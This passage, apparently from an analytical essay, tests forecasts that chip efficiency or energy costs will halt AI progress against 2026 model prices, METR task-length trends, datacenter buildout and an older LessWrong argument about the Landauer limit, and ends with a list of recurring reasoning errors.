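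AI also became much cheaper to use. GPT-6 Astra tied for first in a general index of AI ability that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 9 September. Ten weeks later, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched it at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both new models produce better results with fewer output tokens, so part of the saving probably came from software.

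A lower price doesn't always mean that a model needs less computing, though. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, 31% less than GPT-6 Sol, which had been released a week earlier. New chips can hardly explain such a quick fall. The newer model also wrote 10% to 30% more tokens, at the same listed price per token. But OpenAI had halved its charge for input already stored on its servers, which probably explains much of the difference.

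### What capability gains show about hardware

If models are still improving after the date by which a forecast said hardware would stop them, the forecast was wrong. But this doesn't show that chips are getting better, because companies can also improve models by buying more chips, training differently or writing better software.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to heavier spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. The post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

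The gains also do not refute the rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours is exponential growth in hours, but it is also about five doublings, which is linear progress if each doubling counts as an equal step. Spending on computing grew exponentially over the same period. The rule is hard to test until its supporters say which scale they use to measure progress.

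Faster research is similarly weak evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI has roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a shortage of computing power holding it back. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that computing power is the bottleneck, but doesn't rule out its becoming one later.

A direct test of the hardware claims would measure operations per joule and per dollar for each new chip, always in the same number format. For robots, the most useful figure would be the energy needed to complete a fixed task.

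Several of the forecast dates are still in the future. Dettmers's forecast of one year of scaling runs to 10 December 2026, and the two-year version runs to December 2027. The forecast for rack-level gains also runs to the end of 2027. The one-year version already looks wrong, since SemiAnalysis (2026) counts 60 GW of datacenters under construction and expects 50 GW of new capacity in 2027. The firm is less sure about 2028, but the main risk it names for the United States is a permit freeze in Texas, which isn't a physical limit. The claim that AGI will never happen has no date, so events could refute it but never confirm it.

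### An older argument about energy

*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around 2020, predicted a slowdown for a different reason. An AI winter is a period when progress and investment fall off sharply. The post reasons as follows:

1. Computers became 10¹⁵ times as energy-efficient over eight decades.
2. Switching a transistor on a 2020 chip took 1,175 times the Landauer limit, so only about a thousandfold improvement remains. A computation that used $1,000 of electricity could one day use $1 worth, but no less.
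3. After that, AI would need better algorithms, because more computing would no longer get cheaper. If those algorithms came slowly, so would progress.

According to the post, chips would reach the limit in about 20 years if transistors kept shrinking at the usual pace, or in ten years if energy losses in wires and elsewhere were included. Neither date, around 2040 or 2030, has passed.

Electricity was only 7% of the cost in the post's own main example. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $5 million at market prices, including $350,000 for electricity. Companies could afford much larger training runs long before electricity became their main expense.

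The thousandfold figure is also doubtful and could be too high or too low. To work reliably, each switch on a chip needs about 94 times the Landauer limit, which leaves room for only a 12-fold saving per switch. But a chip could use fewer switches for each calculation. One reader calculated that a PlayStation 5 uses enough energy per operation to erase about 10 billion bits at the limit. The energy of a single switch accounts for only a factor of about a thousand. The rest must come from the number of switches and from waste, both of which engineers can reduce.

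The expected date also depends on the assumed rate of progress. A thousandfold gain in 20 years requires 41% a year, but TSMC's processes now improve by about 15% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 49 years and the 12-fold gain would take 18. So the post's later date could be about right even though its reasoning was wrong.

Several readers objected that algorithms had been improving all along. One cited an OpenAI study in which the computing needed to train an image-recognition model to a given standard fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 72% a year. Another expected solar power to be cheap for anyone willing to run computers only when the sun shone. The post includes an exception for reversible computers, which would escape the limit if anyone could build practical ones.

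Later developments support the readers' view. The post suggested that a computer at the limit would make GPT-4 possible, and perhaps GPT-5. OpenAI released both, and then GPT-6, on chips far from the limit. Version names are not a precise measure of progress, but companies clearly found other ways to make it, mostly by spending more and improving their methods.

The argument applies better to robots than to training runs, its original subject. A datacenter can buy more electricity, and cheaper power lowers its costs. But a robot's battery holds the same amount of energy whatever the price, so how much its onboard computer can do on a charge depends directly on operations per joule.

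### Recurring errors

Several mistakes turn up in these texts, among both optimists and pessimists.

- Comparing one mind with a system that serves many people. A commenter under Dettmers's essay contrasts the 40 W of a brain with the megawatts of advanced AI. A datacenter that draws megawatts can answer a great many people at once, so the fair comparison is the energy used for one task.
- Multiplying gains that may overlap. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that designing chips and software together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That takes nearly seven doublings, and they multiply only if each removes a different source of waste.
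- Judging hardware by a single model. Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI progress, but one model's results depend on its data and training as well as its chips.
- Treating a manufacturing problem as permanent. In an older forum comment, tim_dettmers called memory built in several layers "almost not economically viable" because so much of it came out faulty. Demand for high-bandwidth memory, which is also stacked, has since helped cause the DRAM shortage.
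- Treating a physical maximum as available supply. One reply to the LessWrong post calculated that American computers could use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much power if they captured all the sunlight falling on the country. That would leave none for farms or forests, and the reply gives no date by which anyone could build the panels.
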